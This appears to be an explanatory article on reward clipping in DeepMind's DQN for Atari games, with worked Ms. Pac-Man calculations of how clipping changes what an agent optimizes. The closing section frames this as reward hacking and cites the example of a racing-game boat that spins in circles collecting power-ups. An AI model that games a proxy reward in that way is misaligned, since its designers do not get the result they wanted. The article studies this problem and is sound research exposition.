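# Reward clipping in DQN and how it changed the way agents play Atari games

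## Atari scores, DQN and the clipping rule

Reward clipping simplifies the points from which a game-playing program learns. During training, every gain in points, large or small, counts as +1, every loss counts as −1, and no change counts as 0. The best-known program trained this way is DQN, short for deep Q-network, which the London company DeepMind presented in the journal Nature in February 2015. DQN learned 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, using little more than the screen image and the score. Its designers trained it on clipped points but judged it on each game's unclipped score.

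Atari games are a standard test for learning programs. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) write that the games are appealing because they vary enough to require general competence, people find them challenging, and an independent party developed them, which keeps out the experimenter's bias. Each game also has a score, which an emulator (software that imitates the console) can pass to the program as a measure of success. But a point means something different in each game. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduces this problem by contrasting Pong, where the score changes by one point at a time, with Ms. Pac-Man, where a single ghost can be worth 1,600 points. DQN's designers wanted the same settings to work on every game, so they used clipping to put all the scores on one scale.

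### The basic terms, in Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man the player steers the title character through a maze full of dots, which researchers often call pellets, while four ghosts give chase. A ghost that catches her costs her a life. After she eats an energy pill the ghosts turn blue for a short while and she can eat them instead, each further ghost on the same pill bringing twice as much as the one before. Fruit and pretzels drift through the maze as a bonus. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the usual emulator for this research, refers users to the games' manuals for the details of scoring. These are the values in the manual for the 2600 cartridge, *Ms. Pac-Man*:

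| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Dot | 10 |
| Energy pill | 50 |
| First, second, third and fourth ghost on one pill | 200, 400, 800, 1,600 |
| Cherry | 100 |
| Strawberry | 200 |
| Orange | 500 |
| Pretzel | 700 |
| Apple | 1,000 |
| Pear | 2,000 |
| Banana | 5,000 |

de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2019), in *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the same 10 points for a dot and 100 for a cherry, and use the pair to show what clipping hides, since both become 1. The gap between a dot and the fourth ghost is far wider: on the manual's figures the ghost is worth 160 dots. Clipping turns every entry in the table into +1.

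Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains programs by trial and error. The program that chooses the actions is called the agent, and after each decision it receives a number called the reward. In Atari games the reward is the change in the score, so the agent receives 10 when Ms. Pac-Man eats a dot and 0 when she crosses an empty stretch of corridor. Losing a life also gives a reward of 0, because it takes no points away. It lowers the final score only by reducing the points she can still earn. The rule the agent uses to choose its actions is called its policy. A simple policy would be "Head for the nearest dot unless a ghost is close."

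An agent that cared only about the next reward would never wait beside an energy pill for the ghosts to come near, which is what the manual recommends. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, which DeepMind set to 0.99. A reward loses one percent of its weight for each decision of delay, and half of it after about 69 decisions, or 4.6 seconds at DQN's playing speed. Suppose an energy pill is active, and Ms. Pac-Man eats a dot at once, another dot ten decisions later and her first ghost thirty decisions later. Those events contribute 10 + 9.0 + 147.9, or about 167, to the return.

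Nobody can know the return in advance, so DQN learns to predict it. A Q-value is the return the agent predicts if it takes a given action now and acts well afterwards: at a junction in the maze there is one Q-value for going left, another for going up, and so on. With accurate Q-values, good play is a matter of taking the action with the highest one. To improve its predictions the agent needs something to compare them with, and this is the target:

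target = reward just received + 0.99 × highest Q-value in the next state

When the game ends there is no next state, so the target is the reward alone. At every other step the target is partly a prediction, but it also includes the reward the agent actually received. Over many updates, the predictions for earlier decisions come to reflect the rewards that followed.

### How DQN learns from stored experience

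DQN computes its Q-values with a neural network, which takes the last four screen images, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs one Q-value for each available joystick action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013), the paper in which DeepMind introduced DQN, describes the training loop. At each step, the agent takes either the action with the highest Q-value or a random one, so that it keeps meeting new situations. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. The agent stores each step (the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen) in a memory that holds the latest million steps. It then draws 32 stored steps at random, computes a target for each, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to move the Q-values toward their targets.

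The random draw helps because consecutive screens are so alike that learning from them in order would be inefficient, and because an agent that currently tends to go left would otherwise train mostly on what happens on the left. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's account of the work for general readers, reports that performance fell severely when the team switched off this replay of old experience. The 2015 version of DQN also computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which it updates at intervals. Without that copy, an update that raised a Q-value would often raise its target as well, and the predictions could diverge.

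### Two kinds of clipping

The clipping rule acts on the reward r before any of this learning takes place:

clip(r) = +1 if r > 0, 0 if r = 0, −1 if r < 0

The clipped reward then replaces the real one in the target. In the example above, the dot, the later dot and the ghost contribute 1 + 0.90 + 0.74 to the return, or about 2.6. The ghost made up nearly nine tenths of the raw return, but it contributes the least to the clipped return because it comes last.

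DQN also uses error clipping, which limits the prediction error (the target minus the current Q-value) to between −1 and +1 before the network uses it. This slows the approach to the target, while reward clipping changes the target itself. Suppose an agent predicts 5 for chasing the fourth ghost, catches it for 1,600 points, and predicts 6 for the best next action, which is discounted to 5.94. With the raw reward, the target is 1,605.94, and the error of about 1,601 is clipped to 1. With the clipped reward, the target is 6.94, and the error of 1.94 is also clipped to 1. The two updates are the same size, but if the agent repeats them and the prediction for the next state doesn't change, the first Q-value will climb to about 1,606 and the second will stop near 7.

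*DQN 3.0*, the program DeepMind released so that others could repeat the 2015 experiments, clips rewards and errors at different stages. The "perceive" function clips the reward once per decision, before storing it. The memory therefore holds only rewards of −1, 0 and +1, and the size of the original reward is lost before the network learns from the step. The function that computes the updates clips the error each time the agent draws a step from memory. The code clips rewards by limiting them to between −1 and 1, which would leave a reward of 0.5 unchanged, but Atari scores change in whole numbers, so the result is the same as in the formula.

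*DQN 3.0* adds up the points from each decision before clipping them. The console shows 60 frames a second, and DQN makes a decision only on every fourth, repeating its last action in between. Points can arrive on any of those frames. If Ms. Pac-Man ate two dots on different frames within one decision, adding first would give +1, while clipping each frame first would give +2. The clipping function receives a single number per decision from AleWrap, a companion package that runs the emulator and repeats the action. The test routine adds up these same numbers, unclipped, to get the final score, which would be wrong if AleWrap passed on the points from only one frame in four. Later software kept this order. EnvPool's *Atari*, the documentation of a library for running many games at once, lists frame-skipping before reward clipping. A clipped reward of +1 therefore means that the score rose during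 one decision, regardless of how much it rose or how many times points were added.

### From seven games to 49

Mnih and colleagues already clipped rewards in 2013, but did not yet clip errors. They trained DQN on seven games (Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders) for 10 million frames each. The agent chose an action on every fourth frame, except in Space Invaders, where it used every third frame because the blinking lasers were invisible at intervals of four. They then tested each agent on the unmodified game for a fixed number of steps, with 5% of actions chosen at random, and averaged the real scores.

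The 2015 experiments used a larger version of this design. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each of 49 games, with the same architecture, step size and discount factor. The team chose these settings through an informal search on five of the games, then kept them fixed. The agent now made a decision every fourth frame in all games, because a new processing step merged neighboring frames to remove flicker. In the released code, training runs for 50 million decisions per game, each covering four frames, for a total of 200 million game frames. This matches the Nature paper's figure of around 38 days of play per game, but the paper gives the training length as 50 million frames, which would last less than ten days at 60 frames a second.

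For the final test each agent played its game 30 times, for up to five minutes a time, from varied starting conditions and again with 5% random actions. A professional games tester played the same games under similar limits, without sound and after about two hours' practice on each, and a program that pressed buttons at random supplied a floor. Kumaran and Hassabis give the formula that puts the results on one scale:

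human-normalized score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

If random play earns 200 points in a game and the tester earns 1,200, an agent with 950 points gets 75%. DQN scored above 75% in more than half of the 49 games. The formula uses only raw scores, so a fourth ghost counts for 1,600 points in the test even though it counted for 1 in training.

Besides reward clipping, training also differed from testing in when a game ended. In games with a life counter, losing a life counted as the end of the game during training, so the target excluded all later rewards. During testing, play continued until the last life was lost. The training rule gave the agent a reason to stay alive in games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where dying doesn't reduce the score.

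In the Methods section of the Nature paper, DeepMind's team lists "the game-specific score (with no modification)" among the few things the agent had to work with. That is wrong as a description of what the network learned from, because the team modified the score for training, as it explains a few paragraphs earlier. The phrase is true of the score the emulator supplied and the score used in testing. It is also fair in the sense that nobody adjusted the score by hand to suit a particular game.

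*DQN 3.0* uses the raw score during training only to choose which copies of the network to save. Every 250,000 decisions, it stops to play some test games, and it saves a copy whenever the average raw score beats the previous best. The updates to the network use only clipped rewards.

In 2013, DeepMind's researchers wrote that clipping limited the size of updates so that one step size could serve many games, but that it might affect performance, since the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude". The 2015 paper repeats the warning word for word. Lecture slides at Virginia Tech, credited to David Silver, a co-author of both papers, list the same point under "disadvantages". Neither paper compares the agent with one trained on raw rewards, so neither measures how clipping affected performance. Van Hasselt and colleagues noted in 2016 that the improved versions of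 DQN that soon followed had not addressed the question either.

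## Why DQN's designers clipped the rewards

In the 2015 *Nature* paper *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues repeat the two reasons they gave for clipping in 2013: it limits the scale of "the error derivatives", and it makes it easier to use one learning rate, or step size, for many games. Both reasons concern training, not how the games should be played.

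### One update in two games

DQN's training program measures how wrong a prediction is with a loss, which in the 2013 version is the squared error. With a factor of one half to keep the algebra tidy:

loss = ½ × (target − Q)²

To reduce the loss, the program moves every weight in the network a little:

change in weight = step size × (target − Q) × slope

The slope is how much Q rises per unit increase in that weight. The middle factor is the prediction error, which equals the derivative of the loss with respect to Q, apart from its sign. That derivative is what the designers meant by an error derivative.

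Suppose two untrained agents predict 0 for everything. One wins a point in Pong and receives 1, while the other catches a fourth ghost in Ms. Pac-Man and receives 1,600, so their errors are 1 and 1,600. If the step size is 0.001 and the slope of the prediction with respect to a weight is 1, that weight moves by 0.001 in the Pong network and by 1.6 in the Ms. Pac-Man network. Weights in such networks usually start as small fractions, so a move of 1.6 can wipe out whatever the weight contributed to other predictions. Dividing the step size by 1,600 would make the ghost update safe, but Pong would then need roughly 1,600 times as many updates to learn the same thing. With clipped rewards, both errors are 1 and both weights move by 0.001.

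Some games have more extreme rewards than Ms. Pac-Man. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) puts the rewards in Atlantis at roughly 1,000 times those in Pong. In Asterix, the score counter has six digits and returns to zero at a million. The agent receives this reset as a single reward of −1,000,000 (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021, *Return-based Scaling*), which clipping changes to −1.

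A shared step size also saved a great deal of computing. The designers chose DQN's settings through an informal search on only five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) because a systematic search would have taken too much computing. They then used the same settings for the other 44 games, including Ms. Pac-Man. The agent learned many of those games well, which suggests that the step size worked for them too, although it doesn't show that clipping was necessary.

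### A ceiling on the Q-values

Clipping also limits how large a correct prediction can be. The best possible clipped return comes from scoring on every decision forever:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Clipping keeps every true Q-value between −100 and 100, whatever the game. With raw rewards of up to 1,600, the same calculation gives a limit of 160,000, and the 5,000-point banana would raise it to 500,000. In Pong, the limit is 100 with or without clipping.

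The limit on Q-values also limits the errors. If all predictions stay between −100 and 100, the largest possible error is 200, which occurs when the target is 100 (a reward of 1 plus a discounted future value of 99) and the prediction is −100. Reward clipping alone therefore allows errors above the limit of 1 set by error clipping, but it keeps them far below what raw scores would permit.

In real play, the agent doesn't come close to scoring on every decision. In the Nature paper's plots, the average Q-values for Space Invaders and Seaquest stay below 11, while average scores in Seaquest run into the thousands. In a trace from Breakout, the predicted value is about 17 while the agent clears the lowest bricks, about 21 just before it breaks through the wall, and above 23 once the ball is bouncing along the top.

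Correct values stay within the limit of 100, but a network's predictions can exceed it. Part of each target is itself a prediction, so errors can compound even when every reward is small. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, therefore treated any prediction beyond 100 as wrong. They trained 336 variants of DQN three times on each of 57 games, always with clipped rewards. Predictions passed 100 in 61% of the runs that used neither a separate older copy of the network to compute targets nor a correction for overestimated values. Estimates often exceeded a million before falling back below 100, but none grew without limit.

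### How large targets disturb the lower layers

If the targets in a game are 1,600 times larger, the correct predictions are also 1,600 times larger, so the network may need a bigger update. In their 2016 paper, Van Hasselt and colleagues accept this for the last layer of the network, which turns internal features into Q-values, but they object to the effect on the layers below.

A network with two weights illustrates the argument. The lower weight, v, turns an input of 1 into a feature, and the upper weight, w, turns that feature into a prediction, so Q = w × v. The slope of Q with respect to w is v, and its slope with respect to v is w. The table compares one update at the original scale with one made after the target has doubled and w has doubled to match. Both updates use a step size of 0.01.

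| | Original targets | Doubled targets |
|---|---|---|
| Upper weight w | 10 | 20 |
| Lower weight v | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction Q | 10 | 20 |
| Target | 11 | 22 |
| Error | 1 | 2 |
| Change in w | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Change in v | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The upper weight moves by 0.1% in both cases. The lower weight moves by 10% in one and 40% in the other, although it doesn't need to change when the score doubles. Its update is proportional to the error multiplied by the upper weight, and both have doubled. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore give the rule that each doubling of the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers.

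At 1,600 times the original scale, the lower layers' updates grow by a factor of 1,600², or 2.56 million. A step size small enough to offset this growth would barely change the upper weight, which now needs to change 1,600 times as much, so no single step size suits both the upper and lower layers with this plain form of update.

In plain gradient descent, each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. DQN instead used an optimizer called RMSProp, which divides each weight's update by a running average of the recent size of that weight's gradient. If every error in a game is 1,600 times larger, the division cancels most of the difference, so the calculation above overstates the danger for DQN as DeepMind built it. But RMSProp also evens out the updates in the last layer, where they should grow with the targets, so weights that must become large approach their proper values slowly.

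Results from later agents suggest that a good optimizer can do much of what DQN's designers wanted from clipping. Schaul and colleagues trained R2D2, a more recent relative of DQN, on unclipped Atari rewards using Adam, an optimizer that also adapts to gradient sizes. Rescaling the errors made no meaningful difference to R2D2's overall performance. They attribute this mostly to Adam, and add that earlier researchers had probably tuned the agent to cope with differences in scale. But rescaling helped greatly when they gave the network ten sets of outputs, half for clipped rewards and half for raw ones, because without it the outputs with the largest errors dominated the shared layers.

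### Rare large rewards within one game

DQN's designers could instead have divided every reward in Ms. Pac-Man by 1,600, so that the fourth ghost counted for 1 and a dot for 0.00625, which keeps their ratio intact. But someone would have to know each game's largest reward in advance, and the dots would become very hard to learn from. Because the loss squares the error, one error as large as the ghost's reward adds as much to the loss as 25,600 errors as large as a dot's. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) explains that squared errors make a network use its limited capacity on the few situations with the largest errors, leaving less for the others. An agent walking along a cliff needs to know that stepping off is worse than going on, but not exactly how much worse.

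Van Hasselt and colleagues isolated the effect in a small test without games. They trained a network to read binary numbers and output their values, which ranged from 0 to 1,023, except that every thousandth example had the value 65,535. Of the many step sizes they tried, a very small one, about 0.0003, worked best for ordinary training, though at this size the network hardly improved between the rare examples. With larger steps, the rare examples disrupted the network too much. Pop-Art, their method of continually rescaling the targets while preserving the network's existing predictions, could use a step size ten times larger and did much better. RMSProp, which adapts to the recent size of the gradients, performed much like ordinary training, so this adaptation did not help much when a large target appeared unexpectedly.

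Even continual rescaling can fail if reward sizes within one task differ enough. Dann and Thangarajah built a game called Ponglantis, which begins as Pong and switches to Atlantis once the player has scored ten points. A Pop-Art agent made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong stage. They think this probably happened because Pop-Art began dividing all targets by a large number once the agent reached Atlantis, leaving the learning signal from Pong too weak to maintain the skill needed to get there. They did not test a clipped agent on Ponglantis, but they note that clipping makes this problem less likely because it reduces every reward above 1 to 1. The same reduction erases the difference in value between a dot and a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, which changes what the agent is trying to maximize.

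### Gradient sizes in 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues also measured how much the scale of updates varies. They trained Double DQN, a later version of DQN that reduces overestimation of Q-values, on 57 Atari games with the usual clipping, without clipping, and with Pop-Art instead of clipping. Throughout training, they recorded the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient across all weights. For each setup, they took the median norm for each game and found the range that contained 95% of these medians.

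| Training method | Range holding 95% of the games' median gradient norms |
|---|---|
| No clipping | More than six orders of magnitude |
| Reward and error clipping | Almost four orders of magnitude |
| Pop-Art, no clipping | Less than two orders of magnitude, roughly 1 to 20 |

Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that without clipping or Pop-Art, no step size could suit all the games, because the updates would be far too small in some or far too large in others. This is good evidence for the designers' second reason, but clipping only reduced the problem, since a factor of nearly 10,000 remained. The unclipped agent lacked both reward clipping and error clipping, so we can't tell from this measurement how much each contributed to the reduction.

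Some of the remaining spread probably comes from how often the games give points, because clipping evens out the size of rewards but not their frequency. An agent that scores once every N decisions has an average clipped return of 100/N. That is about 33 for an agent that scores five times a second (every third decision) and about 0.11 for one that scores once a minute (every 900 decisions). The targets differ by a factor of 300 although every reward is 1, and the lower layers can magnify that difference.

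Schaul and colleagues found that the loss also varied between games, by as much as ten orders of magnitude in their R2D2 experiments with raw rewards. Reward clipping and Pop-Art both narrowed the spread, but less than the team's own method, which divides errors by a factor computed from the rewards and returns seen so far.

### Why error clipping was not enough

The 2015 agent also clipped errors, which keeps every error derivative between −1 and +1. That would seem to achieve the designers' first aim without changing the rewards. They kept reward clipping anyway, and reported only that error clipping "further improved the stability" of training. To show which parts of DQN mattered, they disabled the replay memory, the separate target network and the convolutional layers, but they published no such test for either kind of clipping, so the case for needing both is theoretical.

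Error clipping only slows a prediction's approach to its target, and with raw rewards the delay can be very long. Suppose each update closes a tenth of the error. With errors limited to 1, a prediction can rise by at most 0.1 per update, so it needs about 16,000 updates to get from 0 to a guaranteed reward of 1,600. If the reward is clipped to 1, the prediction comes within one percent of it in 44 updates. Large rewards can also still cause large changes in the lower layers. In the two-weight network, error clipping holds the error at 1, but the change in v is still multiplied by the upper weight, which has to grow with the targets.

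Clipping the error also changes what the agent learns when outcomes are uncertain. As the Nature paper explains, it is equivalent to using an absolute-value loss for errors beyond 1. The combination of a squared loss for small errors and an absolute-value loss for large ones is called the Huber loss. A squared loss is lowest at the mean of the targets, which an agent needs to maximize its average return. An absolute-value loss is lowest at the median, as *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (2020) notes.

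Take a simplified ghost hunt, a derivation rather than a measurement. Ms. Pac-Man lunges at a fourth ghost and catches it one time in five. The outcome is settled in one decision and no later rewards follow. The targets are 1,600, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 320 and a median of 0. Error clipping gives each of the four failures a downward pull of at most 1 and the single success an upward pull of exactly 1. They balance when

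4 × Q = 1 × 1, so Q = 0.25

The result is slightly above the median because the loss is still squared for errors smaller than 1. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, give a similar example in which a reward of 100 arrives one time in 100. The mean reward is 1, but the Huber loss is lowest at an estimate of 1/99.

An agent trained on raw rewards with error clipping would thus value the lunge at 0.25 and a certain dot at 10, and would take the dot, although the lunge earns 32 times as much on average. Other odds give these values:

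| Chance of catching the ghost | Mean raw reward | Q with raw rewards and error clipping | Q with both kinds of clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 320 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 2 in 5 | 640 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 3 in 5 | 960 | 1,599.33 | 0.6 |
| 4 in 5 | 1,280 | 1,599.75 | 0.8 |

With raw rewards, the Q-value jumps from almost 0 to almost 1,600 as the chance of a catch passes one half. When rewards are clipped as well as errors, the targets are 0 and 1, so no error exceeds 1 and error clipping never takes effect. The Q-value is then the true mean of the clipped reward, which here is the chance of a catch.

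That makes the prediction accurate, but it doesn't make the choice a good one. A dot the agent is sure to get has a clipped value of 1, so the agent with both kinds of clipping prefers the dot at all four odds of catching the ghost. At three in five and four in five, the agent with raw rewards and error clipping would go for the ghost and score more.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to a full game, where a chase takes many decisions and each target includes a prediction that changes during training. Patterson and colleagues point out that DQN's update does not follow the gradient of any known loss, and that where it settles is an open question. The median is therefore a guide only to the direction of the distortion, not to the Q-values a trained network would produce.

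Later tests also made error clipping look less important than it did in 2015. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020), a re-examination of DQN and its successors, found that a squared loss with Adam was far better than DQN's original pairing of the Huber loss with RMSProp. That comparison changes both the loss and the optimizer, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The paper suggests that reward clipping already removes many of the extreme values the Huber loss is meant to protect against, so the Huber loss might add little in Atari.

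## What an agent trained on clipped rewards is asked to do

Clipping keeps the timing and sign of every reward but discards its size. An agent trained on clipped rewards should therefore gain points as often and as early as possible, and lose them as rarely and as late as possible, regardless of how many points each event is worth. This is the same as maximizing the score in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man the two goals can require opposite choices.

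### A count of gains and losses

When clipped rewards go into the formula for the return, a gain t decisions from now contributes γᵗ and a loss contributes −γᵗ. The clipped return is therefore the difference between two sums:

clipped return = (sum of γᵗ over decisions that gain points) − (sum of γᵗ over decisions that lose points)

Apart from discounting, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes the number of gains minus the number of losses. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe this as optimizing "the frequency of rewards, rather than their sum".

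Dann and Thangarajah give an example with five successive rewards of 1, 4, 11, −4 and −10. The raw return is 2.25. The clipped return, from three gains and two losses, is

1 + 0.99 + 0.980 − 0.970 − 0.961 = 1.04

If the last reward were −1,000 instead of −10, the raw return would drop to about −949, but the clipped return would still be 1.04. An agent can therefore have a positive clipped return while losing many points.

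Mnih and colleagues found that in Space Invaders, DQN gave high values to screens full of enemy ships and to nearly empty ones, because clearing the last few ships brings a full new screen. It gave lower values to half-cleared screens. This pattern is consistent with DQN predicting how many targets are within reach, though an agent trained on raw points might well show it too.

### When the best policy stays the same

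If every gain in a game is worth c points and every loss takes away c points, clipping divides every reward by c. This also divides every return by c, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In Pong, c is 1, so clipping changes nothing and DQN's Q-values are still in points. In a trace from the Nature paper, the value of moving the paddle away from an approaching ball falls to −0.9, close to the −1 reward for a miss.

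Clipping doesn't always change the best policy in a game with rewards of different sizes. If a blue ghost is in the corridor where Ms. Pac-Man is about to eat dots anyway, she can eat both. Clipping can change the best policy when she has to give up several small rewards to get a large one.

In a game without losses, there is a limit to how much an agent can give up by counting. Let m be the smallest gain possible in one decision and M the largest. A policy with a clipped return of N has a raw return between m × N and M × N. If N* is the highest clipped return any policy can reach, the policy that reaches it earns at least m × N* in raw rewards, and no policy can earn more than M × N*. So:

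raw return of the best clipped policy ≥ (m / M) × best possible raw return

When all gains are the same size, the guarantee is 100%. In Ms. Pac-Man, it is 1/160 based on dots worth 10 points and a fourth ghost worth 1,600, and the 5,000-point banana lowers it to 1/500. An agent may do better than this worst case, but the guarantee is too weak to rule out very poor play. Games with losses of different sizes have no such guarantee, as the example with the loss of 1,000 shows.

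### Fifteen dots or four ghosts

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man has just eaten an energy pill, and the ghosts will stay blue for another 60 decisions, or four seconds. The timings in this example are illustrative. She has two possible plans.

- Plan A: she eats a dot every 4 decisions, 15 in all, and catches no ghosts.
- Plan B: she eats no dots and catches the four ghosts at decisions 30, 40, 50 and 60.

The clipped return of plan A is a geometric series:

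0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + … + 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.99⁴ × (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) / (1 − 0.99⁴) = 11.04

Each dot is worth 10 points, so the raw return is 110.4. Plan B works out as follows:

| Ghost | Decision | Clipped reward, discounted | Raw reward, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (200) | 30 | 0.740 | 147.9 |
| Second (400) | 40 | 0.669 | 267.6 |
| Third (800) | 50 | 0.605 | 484.0 |
| Fourth (1,600) | 60 | 0.547 | 875.5 |
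| Total | | 2.56 | 1,775 |

Plan B is 16 times as good as plan A on raw rewards, but clipping makes plan A more than four times as good as plan B. On the scoreboard, plan A would earn 150 points and plan B would earn 3,000.

This result doesn't depend on the value of a dot. Van Hasselt and colleagues say a dot is worth 25 points, while the cartridge's manual lists 10. At 25 points, plan A's raw return would be 276, still less than a sixth of plan B's, and the clipped returns wouldn't change.

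Plan A would still have the higher clipped return if Ms. Pac-Man went back for the 15 dots after catching the ghosts. Eating them over the next 60 decisions would raise plan B's clipped return to 8.6, compared with 11.04 for plan A. This assumes that she earns nothing more after plan A. She would usually earn more, because a new maze begins when she clears the last dot, according to Arcade History's *Ms. Pac-Man [Model CX2675]*.

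### How close the ghosts would have to be

Four ghosts add at most 4 to the clipped return, so they alone can't match 15 dots, however close they are. But a shorter chase leaves time to eat dots too. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man catches the ghosts at equal intervals, starting one interval from now, and then eats a dot every 4 decisions until decision 60. The alternative is still plan A, with a clipped return of 11.04 and a raw return of 110.

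| Decisions per ghost | Clipped return of chasing | Raw return of chasing | Better choice on clipped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.98 | 2,802 | Chase |
| 4 | 11.04 | 2,707 | Either |
| 5 | 10.13 | 2,615 | Dots |
| 10 | 6.10 | 2,200 | Dots |

An agent trained on clipped rewards should chase ghosts only if it can eat them faster than dots. If it could eat one ghost every 5 decisions, or three a second, it should still eat dots instead, even though chasing ghosts would bring more than 20 times the raw return.

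Ghosts also become more attractive when dots are scarcer. If the ghosts stay where they were in plan B but Ms. Pac-Man can reach a dot only every 15 decisions, the dots have a clipped return of 2.78, still more than the ghosts' 2.56. With a dot every 20 decisions, the dots' return falls to 2.03, and the ghosts become the better choice. An agent that plays perfectly for clipped rewards might therefore ignore ghosts in a full maze and hunt them in a nearly empty one.

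### Indifference and preference

A dot and a fourth ghost that are equally far away add the same amount to the clipped return, so clipping gives the agent no reason to prefer either if everything afterwards is the same. The agent prefers dots only where they come sooner or more often. In principle, getting a dot one decision sooner is enough, since a reward of 1 is worth only 0.99 if it comes one decision later, but errors in a trained network's predictions can easily hide a difference of 0.01.

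Events that earn the same clipped reward rarely have the same consequences. When Ms. Pac-Man eats a ghost, its eyes must return to the chamber in the center of the maze before it can chase her again, which gives her more time to eat dots. An agent trained on clipped rewards can learn this advantage because it affects later rewards. But it has no way to learn that the fourth ghost is worth eight times as many points as the first.

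An agent's indifference to the size of rewards can lower its score even when no smaller reward competes for its time. Dann and Thangarajah point out that in Bowling, clipping makes a strike look no better than hitting a single pin. The reward for the throw therefore gives the agent no reason to improve its aim. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe similar indifference in Ms. Pac-Man, where the clipped agent didn't avoid ghosts but valued them no more than pellets.

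### A horizon of a few seconds

DQN makes 100 decisions in under seven seconds. A reward that far away has 37% of its original weight, and one twelve seconds away has 16%. Van Hasselt and colleagues call such agents "fairly myopic" because they consider only the next dozen or so seconds.

A large enough raw reward can partly offset this discounting. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent trained on raw rewards and choosing between a 10-point dot now and the 1,600-point fourth ghost later should be willing to wait up to 504 decisions for the ghost, or more than half a minute, because 1,600 × 0.99⁵⁰⁴ is just over 10. An agent trained on clipped rewards should take the dot immediately, because clipping reduces both rewards to 1 and discounting makes the later one worth less.

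This makes it hard to justify the manual's advice to wait beside an energy pill until the ghosts come near. If Ms. Pac-Man waits for 20 decisions when she could have been eating a dot every 4 decisions, she gives up five dots with a clipped return of 4.4, which is more than she could get by catching even four ghosts at once after the wait.

But the short horizon can also make raw rewards misleading. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man can catch a fourth ghost now, but another ghost will certainly kill her straight afterwards. If she lets it go, she can keep eating a dot every 4 decisions. Because losing a life ended the game in DQN's training, the choice looks like this:

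| | Catch the ghost and die | Keep eating dots indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Raw return | 1,600 | 244 |
| Clipped return | 1 | 24.4 |

An agent trained on raw rewards should take the ghost and die. Yet at one dot every 4 decisions, Ms. Pac-Man would earn the same 1,600 points from dots in 640 decisions, or 43 seconds. If she could have survived longer than that, the clipped agent's choice would give the higher score. Discounting leaves out most of the value of a long life, and clipping happens to correct for this by shrinking the reward for risking it. Van Hasselt and colleagues also attribute a raw-reward agent's lower score in Time Pilot to the short horizon that discounting creates. The clipped agent played that game more safely.

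### The case for counting

In many Atari games, players routinely score by eating dots, breaking bricks or shooting enemy ships, and a player who keeps scoring this way is usually also surviving and making progress. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore call maximizing the frequency of rewards "a fairly reasonable heuristic in Atari", even though they were proposing a replacement for clipping.

Counting also gives the agent a denser learning signal, because small, common rewards get the same weight as large, rare ones, though the number of rewards stays the same. Spectral DQN, which Dann and Thangarajah propose in place of clipping, makes this easier to see. It splits each reward into parts, each limited to between −1 and 1, and learns a separate prediction for each part. In their main example, the first part covers the first point of a reward, the second covers the next 2 points, the third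 the next 4, and the width keeps doubling. A dot worth 10 points fills the first three parts and three eighths of the fourth. A fourth ghost fills ten parts and a little over half of the eleventh.

For whole-number scores, the first part is exactly the clipped reward. It is nonzero every time the score changes, while the higher parts are nonzero only for large rewards, so training on clipped rewards keeps the most frequent part of the signal and discards the rest. The agent gets frequent feedback about how to move through the maze and stay alive, skills it also needs to catch ghosts. But once it has those skills, the clipped reward gives it no extra reason to go after ghosts.

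An agent that counts rewards has no guidance until it finds the first one, and clipping can't change that. Mnih and colleagues say Montezuma's Revenge remained a major challenge because it requires planning over longer periods.

Van Hasselt and colleagues object that clipping builds in knowledge about Atari. It relies on the assumption that scoring often is about as useful as scoring a lot. Someone familiar with these games might guess this, but there is no general reason to expect it. This matters even if the assumption is good for most of the 49 games, because DQN's designers wanted an agent that could learn many tasks with very little prior knowledge.

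Ignoring the size of gains and losses would be a mistake in investing, for example. A strategy that makes $1 on each of nine trades and loses $100 on the tenth has a clipped total of 8 and a real total of −$91. One that loses $1 on each of nine trades and makes $100 on the tenth has a clipped total of −8 and a real total of $91. An agent trained on clipped profits would choose the first strategy, which loses money.

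### Whether this is reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent does well on the reward it was given but badly on what its designers wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the well-known example of a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The paper calls the reward used in training the proxy and the one the designers care about the true reward. For DQN, the clipped reward is the proxy and the raw reward is the true reward.

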